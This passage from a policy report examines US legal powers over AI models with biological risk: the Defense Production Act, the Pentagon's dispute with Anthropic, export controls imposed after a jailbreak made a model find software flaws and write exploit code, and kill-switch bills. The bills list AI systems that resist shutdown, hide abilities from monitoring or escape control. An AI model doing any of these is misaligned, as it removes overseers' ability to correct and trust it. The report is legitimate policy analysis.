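President Biden used the Act for a different purpose in October 2023, when his executive order on AI directed the Department of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and what their safety tests had found. Until official testing standards existed, they had to report any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use.

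The order set a lower computing threshold for biological models, one of the few rules anywhere that would have singled out a specialised genome model. The largest version of Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold, but the order placed the reporting duty on "companies", and Evo 2 came from a non-profit institute.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used this power to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety test results. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

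Critics argued that the order stretched a wartime law. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union objected that neither Congress nor the industry had agreed on what made AI safe, and that the order would make the executive branch a gatekeeper. It also doubted that AI could soon help design weapons of mass destruction, noting that no one had yet claimed a prize for a model that could match a Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. AI has since far surpassed that standard, so the second argument is now much weaker. The first still has force, because a survey of industrial capacity is not obviously the right tool for checking whether a product is dangerous.

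The government argued that it could not rely on AI for national defence without knowing which models were reliable and who might steal them. That argument is reasonable for a model the military might use, but harder to make for a small genome model whose main relevance to defence is that somebody might misuse it. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

The episode is still useful as a precedent, because a section 705 survey is the closest substitute for the missing federal duty to report dangerous test results. While the Act remains in force, Commerce could send every large developer the same questions about its biological tests without a new law. The Act limits publication of confidential answers, which would protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details private. However, a survey covers only what officials think to ask, and a later president can end it.

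### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The most serious confrontation with an AI company over the Act concerned military use and surveillance, not biology. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to allow every lawful use. The Pentagon threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would either compel the company under the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

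Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon chose the designation and never issued an order under the Act.

The government made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's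 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither ruling decides what the Defense Production Act allows. In September, President Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested such laws against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Commerce's reporting duty is only a partial exception, because no developer challenged it in court.

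The appeals ruling could weaken biosecurity safeguards. Many of the safeguards that developers rely on, such as updating filters or cutting off a suspicious user, require continuing control over the model. If the government considers a company a risky supplier because it has that control, a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to give some of it up. A court could distinguish a military system from a public chatbot, but companies may become wary of keeping control before any court does so.

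### A confirmed engineered outbreak

Suppose laboratories confirm that a virus spreading between people in several American cities was engineered. A vaccine company has a federal contract to design a countermeasure. Officials want to issue three orders under the Act, and the legal basis is much stronger for some than for others.

| Order | Well established | Open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A developer must give the designers priority computing | Officials can put an order for a service the company already sells ahead of other orders | Whether they can redirect computers that the company keeps for its own use |
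| A laboratory must run tests | HHS can give priority to tests the laboratory already offers | Whether a laboratory must take on a new kind of work |
| A developer must remove a safeguard | A company can agree to supply a less restricted model | Whether officials can force it to change the model |

The computing order is the simplest of the AI requests. If the developer sells access to its model through an API, the designers could place a priority order for a large amount of use, and the developer would have to serve them before other customers. The developer might also need to pass the priority rating to the company that runs its data centres. To deliver on time, the developer would probably have to slow some of its own training. This would be a new use of Title I, but it closely resembles asking a factory to fill a government order first.

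A demand for the chips themselves would be more doubtful. A developer that has never rented out its chips could argue that it does not supply that service, which is a recognised ground for rejecting a priority order. Officials could then try allocation, which covers "facilities" as well as materials and services. The wording is broad enough to support this use, but no court has applied it to a private company's AI computers.

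The laboratory order has the clearest basis, because the Act's health programme exists to obtain services like diagnostic testing. But a priority rating can't create trained staff, and officials can't order technicians to come to work, because Title I excludes employment contracts. A rating also doesn't override other laws, so a laboratory working with live virus would still need suitable containment, and registration under the select-agent rules if the virus was on the list.

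A cloud laboratory would probably have to accept a priority order for routine experiments that it already sells, but a university research group that has never offered tests would have a better reason to refuse. Many scientists would volunteer, as they did during COVID-19, and officials would need compulsion mainly when a company had to put the government's order ahead of a paying customer's.

The law is most uncertain on the request to remove a safeguard. The designers might need this, because filters that block dangerous questions about viruses can also block a vaccine scientist's questions. The government could argue that a less restricted model is only a version of a product the developer already makes. Several developers supplied such versions, without the usual filters, for the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, and OpenAI offers its life-sciences model to vetted biodefence organisations.

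The developer could answer that the Act lets the government buy its product sooner, but not redesign it. The strength of that answer depends on the safeguard. Some safeguards are separate programs that filter a user's questions, and the company can switch them off for one customer in minutes. Others come from training the model to refuse, and removing them means training it again, which looks much more like making a new product. The company might also claim that the order compels it to write code and produce speech against its will. A court worried about the scale of the power might want clearer wording from Congress, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down the global tariffs in February 2026.

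A narrow order would be easier to defend on legal and safety grounds. Officials could ask for fewer restrictions for 20 named scientists, on monitored accounts, for 60 days. Removing the filter for all users would give the same help to whoever made the virus, who might be working on another. The Act does not require the order to be narrow, so its scope would depend on whoever wrote it.

### Capacity agreed in advance

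Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the government should settle most of these matters before an outbreak. They propose a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve, in which companies would promise part of their capacity for the government to use in an emergency. The reserve would not be a stockpile, and the companies would keep their laboratories and equipment.

The proposal responds to what happened with COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists designed candidates in days and regulators authorised the first ones within a year, but producing enough for the whole country took much longer. Officials had the Defense Production Act and a great deal of money, yet still had to negotiate with manufacturers one at a time. AI may widen this gap between design and production by shortening the design stage further. Existing programmes don't solve the problem, because the Strategic National Stockpile holds finished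 products and the main federal fund for countermeasures does not reserve factories in advance.

The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a program dating from 1951 in which airlines commit aircraft and crews that the military can call on in a crisis. In return, airlines receive a guaranteed minimum of government business and priority for peacetime military contracts, even if the military never calls on them. An airline must pledge at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four crews for each. The contracts were worth $2.1 billion in 2023 and $736.5 million in 2024. The military has activated the fleet only three times, for the 1990–91 Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan.

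A biological reserve could work similarly. A company might promise to make a fixed share of its sequencing machines or vaccine production available by a set deadline for each level of emergency. Commerce could use a section 705 survey to find out which companies have spare capacity, and a section 708 agreement would let competitors divide up the work. The government could still issue priority orders if a company broke its promise.

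The comparison with airlines is imperfect. A passenger aircraft does much the same job in a crisis as at any other time, while a new virus may need a test or vaccine that no company has made before. Airlines also value the fleet's contracts because the military flies people and cargo all the time. The government buys less sequencing in years without a major outbreak, so it might have to create work to keep companies interested. Some of that work would be useful anyway, such as the routine monitoring of wastewater for new viruses that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want greatly expanded.

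The proposal would also need legislation to last. Congress has written the air fleet into law, but no statute specifically lets HHS reserve private laboratory capacity in peacetime. HHS could begin with its existing contracting powers, though a later administration might let the contracts lapse. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also see a need for a system to certify that promised laboratories can do the work.

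Advance contracts would be especially useful for AI developers, because they could resolve the dispute about safeguards without going to court. A contract could specify which scientists would get a less restricted model, who would monitor them and when their access would end. The developer could test that version for dangerous behaviour in advance. Even a company that would fight an order to weaken its model might accept those terms before an emergency, and if it refused, the government would find out early.

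### Whether the Act has outgrown its purpose

Many critics of the Act want Congress to narrow it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law for wartime mobilisation has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. He says administrations of both parties have used an expanding definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

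Recent examples support him. The Biden administration used the Act to promote clean energy. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The administration said this would lower fuel prices, but experts were sceptical, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports. Later that month Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described funding for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

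Defenders reply that these uses justify supervising the Act, not giving it up. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who has worked with Republicans to renew it, calls it an important tool for responding to emergencies and rebuilding supply chains, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025). Some critics partly agree. *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports using the Act where markets fail to address a national security concern and objects only to opportunistic uses.

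A pandemic is a good example of such a failure. No company can profitably keep a large laboratory idle for an outbreak that may never come, and when an outbreak does come, the highest bidder for tests may not be the hospital that needs them most. Using the Act to obtain tests or vaccines is much closer to its original purpose than using it to subsidise a refinery. The criticism is more persuasive when applied to AI safety reports, and most persuasive when applied to a threat to compel a company because it disagrees with the Pentagon about surveillance.

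Most of the spending that critics object to comes from Title III, but the compulsory powers pose the greatest danger to an AI or biotechnology company. H.R. 7688 would let the President use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also loosen Title III's spending controls by raising the limit on money carried over from year to year from $750 million to $2 billion and removing a requirement for Congress to approve certain large purchases and subsidies.

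The limit on Title I would not hinder the response to an engineered outbreak, since HHS could declare a public health emergency on the first day. It would make it harder to issue priority orders in response to a worrying test result or a contract dispute, unless the President declared a national emergency, which is easy to do. Congress could create a stronger safeguard by specifying what officials may demand from an AI developer. The law could guarantee priority access to services the company already sells and require separate court approval before anyone forces a change to the model itself.

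## Government power to stop or restrict an AI model

The Defense Production Act mainly helps the government obtain things from companies, so making a company withdraw a product takes a different power. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to do this, and two of Anthropic's newest models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Although the dispute concerned hacking, it is the best guide to how officials might act against a model with dangerous biological abilities.

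### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations because its hacking abilities were so strong. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary process for examining the most capable models before release.

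A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other outside partners. The developer and the officials then choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access.

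The order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary process leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

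Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

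The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws the jailbroken model found were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write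 the same demonstration code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the ability from attackers.

Commerce gave no technical details in its letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that such letters did not require a formal review.

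### How Anthropic restored access

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

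Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may matter more for biology than the filter does, because "national security" is broader than the hacking abilities that the June order covers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the controls on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on them, which made a ruling on those powers less likely.

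### OpenAI's release and the August framework

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to delay a product without being ordered to. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. Axios called this the first such request before a model's release.

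OpenAI began with about 20 companies the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The administration finished the framework for future reviews by its early-August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but then decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework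 close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry feared companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

### What a cyber review leaves open for biology

The June order calls for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and mentions no other danger, so a model could be very good at virology and still fall below the threshold. The order names no health agency among those designing the review, and an intelligence agency that specializes in codes and computer networks makes the final decision.

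For the largest general-purpose models, this gap may be small in practice. A model that excels at hacking will often be good at biology too, so officials may get early access to it. CAISI's parent agency has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the order does not require a biological test, and it allows developers to set conditions on how officials use their access.

The gap is much wider for specialised biological models. A genome model like Evo 2 can't hack anything, so it would never qualify as a covered frontier model under a test of cyber capabilities, however well it designed viruses.

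The plan for early access also suits software better than biology. A bank that gets a model a month early can find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have the same tool. A vaccine company would struggle to develop and distribute a new vaccine in that time, but DNA suppliers could use the month to check whether their screening software detects sequences the model designs. A biological version of the review would need to include these suppliers among its trusted partners.

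### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds in its June letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

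The second ground fits the letter badly, because Commerce restricted every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. A larger problem for both grounds is that export law applies to exports, and it is unclear whether someone who types a question into a chatbot has received one. That depends on what the government says it is controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible targets.

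| Target | Legal basis | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Strongest, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model | Restricts foreign employees, but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item | Could justify a wider ban only if the developer's filters don't work |
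| All use of the model | Weakest, because Commerce has long treated remote use of software as a service | Cuts off every foreign user |

Anthropic read the letter as controlling all use. Commerce had taken a different view of remote software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

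The government could answer that heavy use of a model can transfer some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Under Commerce's rules, potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out their source code.

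The legal case might be stronger for biology. Export rules already cover many dangerous pathogens and toxins and the technology for producing them, so a model's detailed instructions for making a listed virus could count as controlled information. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the Commerce Department has also long used private letters to stop exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Using that power against a biological danger would fit its purpose better than using military intelligence concerns to justify restrictions over a jailbreak in a public chatbot.

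Export law would still be a poor way to stop a biological attack. It restricts foreigners, so an American planning an attack at home could legally keep using the model. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If developers build reliable nationality checks to avoid another global shutdown, the next letter will not affect Americans.

### Emergency economic powers

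The government could also restrict an AI model under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions law. Once the President declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the Act allows the government to block many kinds of transaction in which a foreigner has an interest. The law covers services as well as goods, so officials would not have to prove that using a model is an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already ban some cloud services.

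Officials would also need a suitable emergency declaration. One candidate covers foreign threats to American information technology, but it was written with imports in mind and requires agencies to identify particular foreign adversaries. President Clinton's 1994 declaration on weapons proliferation would be a closer match for biology, since it is based on the same Act and names biological weapons.

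Unlike export law, IEEPA is limited by the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using it to restrict "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are informational materials, and that argument might be even stronger for a published biological model. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling also rejected a broad reading of IEEPA.

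Even if a court accepted the government's theory, sanctions would work best against named people and organisations. They could make it illegal for an American company to sell model access to a foreign weapons institute, such as one behind the cases Anthropic described in September. But they would not give officials general control over what a developer may release in the United States.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

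Some members of Congress want to give officials explicit power to shut down an AI model. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917. CyberScoop links the bill to recent incidents in which AI agents broke through their safeguards and hacked other companies.

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices |
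| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and took at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year |
| Who issues an order? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What can an order require? | Proportionate action, from suspending particular users to shutting the system down |
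| How can a company appeal? | It can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and an appeals court to review the order within 60 days |
| How long does an order last? | The bill sets no limit |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations |

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to carry out such an order at all times. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

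An order is possible only after a covered incident has happened. The bill lists four kinds of incident: an AI system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, escapes its developer's control, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill does not define catastrophic harm.

This list covers misbehavior by an AI system much better than it covers misuse by a person. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a virus, its developer would not have intended that, but it could count as the fourth kind of incident only after it caused deaths or damage. Officials could argue that the jailbreak was a loss of control, because the model had ignored its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. But the bill's definition requires the model to pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its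 operator intended, and the developer could reply that the model was only doing what its user asked.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. A test showing that a model can guide novices through making a virus might be the earliest warning officials get, but they could not base an order on it.

The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and would have to consider biological abilities in doing so. But these updates could not change the list of incidents or remove the bill's exemption for anyone who provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. That exemption would protect many developers of biological models.

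### Other proposals to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would allow earlier action. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The power would cover a model's development and use inside the company as well as its release.

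According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill's threshold for catastrophe matches the one in the three state laws. A biological attack could easily meet that threshold. Officials would have more difficulty with the word "imminent", because even if a test shows that a model can help make a dangerous virus, an attack might still be months away or never happen. Congress could avoid disputes over the word by specifying which biological test results are enough to meet the requirement.

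The bill would also give Commerce better evidence for an emergency order. According to BillTrack50, licensed independent organisations would continually assess the largest developers, so Commerce would not have to rely on a report from a business partner.

British legislators have proposed letting the government shut down data centres that run AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the campaign group ControlAI. The amendment, set out in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed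 a similar power in the House of Lords, where members were still submitting amendments to the bill in late August.

This approach doesn't depend on the developer's size or nationality, but closing a whole data centre could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Shutting down only the AI system is therefore much more useful, provided officials know where the model is running.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes the earliest intervention, giving the government the power to block risky training before a finished model exists. Frontier developers would also face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside their laboratories. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports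 that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

Sacks has a point that large companies can bear such requirements more easily than new competitors. But the plan would also let officials halt Anthropic's most valuable projects. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei had already argued for a power to block a model's deployment when outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

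### Two biological cases

Two hypothetical cases show how these powers would differ in practice. In the first, testers find a jailbreak that makes a hosted frontier model guide people through producing a dangerous virus. In the second, a non-profit laboratory has published the weights of a small genome model, and people in several countries have already downloaded them.

| Power | Hosted frontier model | Small open-weight model copied abroad |
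|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Only if the developer cooperates | No |
| Export controls | Foreign users only, and open to challenge | No |
| IEEPA | Foreign users only, and open to challenge | Could punish some foreign users, but not remove their copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful before anyone dies | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the risk is "imminent" | No |
| UK amendment | Only if the model runs in a British data centre | Only for copies in British data centres |
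| Amodei's proposal | Could block a dangerous successor | No |

The government can realistically solve the problem of the hosted model because the developer has the only copy, knows which accounts have used the jailbreak and can change the model's filters. The FRONTIER Act would fit best because it lets officials act before anyone has died and without treating a conversation as an export.

A full shutdown should rarely be necessary. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve the June dispute, and the technical fix was one new filter. In a biological case, an order could first require the developer to block detailed virology questions from unvetted users. Vaccine researchers with verified accounts could keep working, and people using the model for software or translation would be unaffected. If the filter failed, officials could suspend the model. The AI Kill Switch Act is better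 drafted on this point because it directs the Secretary to consider graduated measures, such as disabling one ability, when writing the rules for companies.

None of the proposals would let the government restrict the open-weight model once it is published. Export rules generally exempt published software, and an order to the developer would not affect copies held by others. Most of the proposals would not have applied before publication either. Even the largest version of Evo 2 falls far below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million computing threshold, and a non-profit laboratory that gives its model away earns no revenue from it.

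A power to block training could in theory have prevented the model, but only if officials had known about the project. A large company's training run needs thousands of chips and is hard to hide, but a smaller team can rent the chips to train a biological model and needs very few to retrain an existing one. Shutting down a data centre wouldn't help much, because people can run a small model on an office computer.

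For models like this, the government would get more from a standing duty to test before release, combined with screening by DNA suppliers.

### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

The events of June and July led critics to argue that the administration had created a licensing system without asking Congress. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes that the government now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. He thinks OpenAI accepted a limited release partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

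Secrecy adds to the concern. Conner points out that an administration could approve one political party but not the other as a trusted partner before an election, or delay a model while approving a competitor's. He has no evidence that either has happened. But the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so it is reasonable to ask whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way.

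The administration's defenders can reply that its order expressly rejects licensing and that no law penalises a developer for refusing a review. The framework did not exist on 12 June, so Commerce could not have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join it. Sacks says export controls were a last resort after the company declined to fix a specific danger. GPT-5.6 got its broad approval within two weeks, much less time than most government licences take. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

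Kessler undermined part of this defence at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. If companies expect export controls for refusing a review, the review is hardly voluntary.

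"Licensing" therefore fairly describes the system's effect on the largest developers, though not the law. These companies wait for permission, which is the main burden of licensing, but they don't get the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that normally come with a licence. The term doesn't apply to a university that publishes a biological model, because nobody reviews the model.

### Proposed checks

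Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the decision. These checks would apply whichever law the government used. Otherwise, officials could avoid a new statute's limits by sending another export letter.

Neither House bill had become law by early December 2026, and both face the same January deadline as the DNA screening bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would need changes to meet Conner's standard. It requires a report to Congress after an order and allows court review. But asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the company's request is automatically denied if the Secretary does not respond within five days. An order with no end date could also outlast the danger that justified it.

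Publishing the criteria would help companies more than any appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce identify the technical features that concern it and put them in a public export-control category meant for new technologies. But Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Some secrecy is reasonable for biology, since a detailed list of test questions could teach people what to look for. Officials could still publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the questions confidential.

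Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to the June controls would have scored low on the first measure.

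The scale would need adjusting for biology because it might make a biological jailbreak look less urgent than it is. Using correct instructions for a virus still takes laboratory skill, whereas someone can run working attack code immediately. But nobody can recall a virus after its release, as companies can repair software after an attack. A biological scale should therefore give more weight to how much harm could follow than to how quickly.

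Clear criteria would also protect the flow of information to the government. Amazon's researchers found a flaw and reported it, and Anthropic soon lost its two newest products. If companies can't predict which findings will lead to a shutdown, they have a reason to test less thoroughly or describe problems vaguely. That would be particularly harmful in biology, where officials depend on companies to volunteer dangerous test results.

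## International arrangements and rules outside the United States

The powers described so far belong to single governments, but much of what they try to control crosses borders. Developers in at least 76 countries have made AI-enabled biological tools, and people anywhere can download the open-weight ones. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases used Claude from places where the company does not offer it. If an American DNA supplier turns a customer away, the customer can try one abroad, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory can reach other countries within days. The July 2026 US research policy deals with foreign work mainly by withholding American funding, which does not affect laboratories that never received it.

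International law fills few of these gaps because it mostly binds states. A treaty usually affects a company or university only after a government passes a law to carry it out.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has the widest scope of the international arrangements, and nearly every country has joined. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban applies whatever an agent's origin or method of production, so it covers a virus designed by AI. Members must not help anyone else obtain such weapons, and must prevent people in their territory from making them. The United Kingdom bans them through the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

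The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention software, and its ban on development depends on purpose. A government that used a genome model to design a weapon would probably violate the ban, but a university that published the same model for vaccine research would not. The ban therefore does little to control tools that people build for good reasons and others later misuse.

The Biological Weapons Convention is also hard to enforce. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The Convention has no inspectors who could have settled the matter. Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch violators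 and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence programmes.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, though any permanent member can veto an inquiry into itself. Russia requested an investigation in 2022, making allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for it. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate, but only when someone has allegedly used a biological weapon.

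Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, summarise a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. They conclude that the Biological Weapons Convention has proved unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members. They would keep it and add other arrangements for different parts of the problem. They suggest a trade association for biotechnology companies as a useful first step.

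A working group has spent four years discussing ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had only five days of negotiation left after its August session. It must make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, for a review conference in 2027. Delegates made progress on a mechanism for assessing new science, including how often it would report to members. They remained divided over transfers of materials and technology. Some governments wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons.

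The group met again on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A scientific body looks easier to agree on than inspections. It could tell members when AI had changed which weapons were feasible, but not whether anyone was making them.

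### Resolution 1540 and export controls

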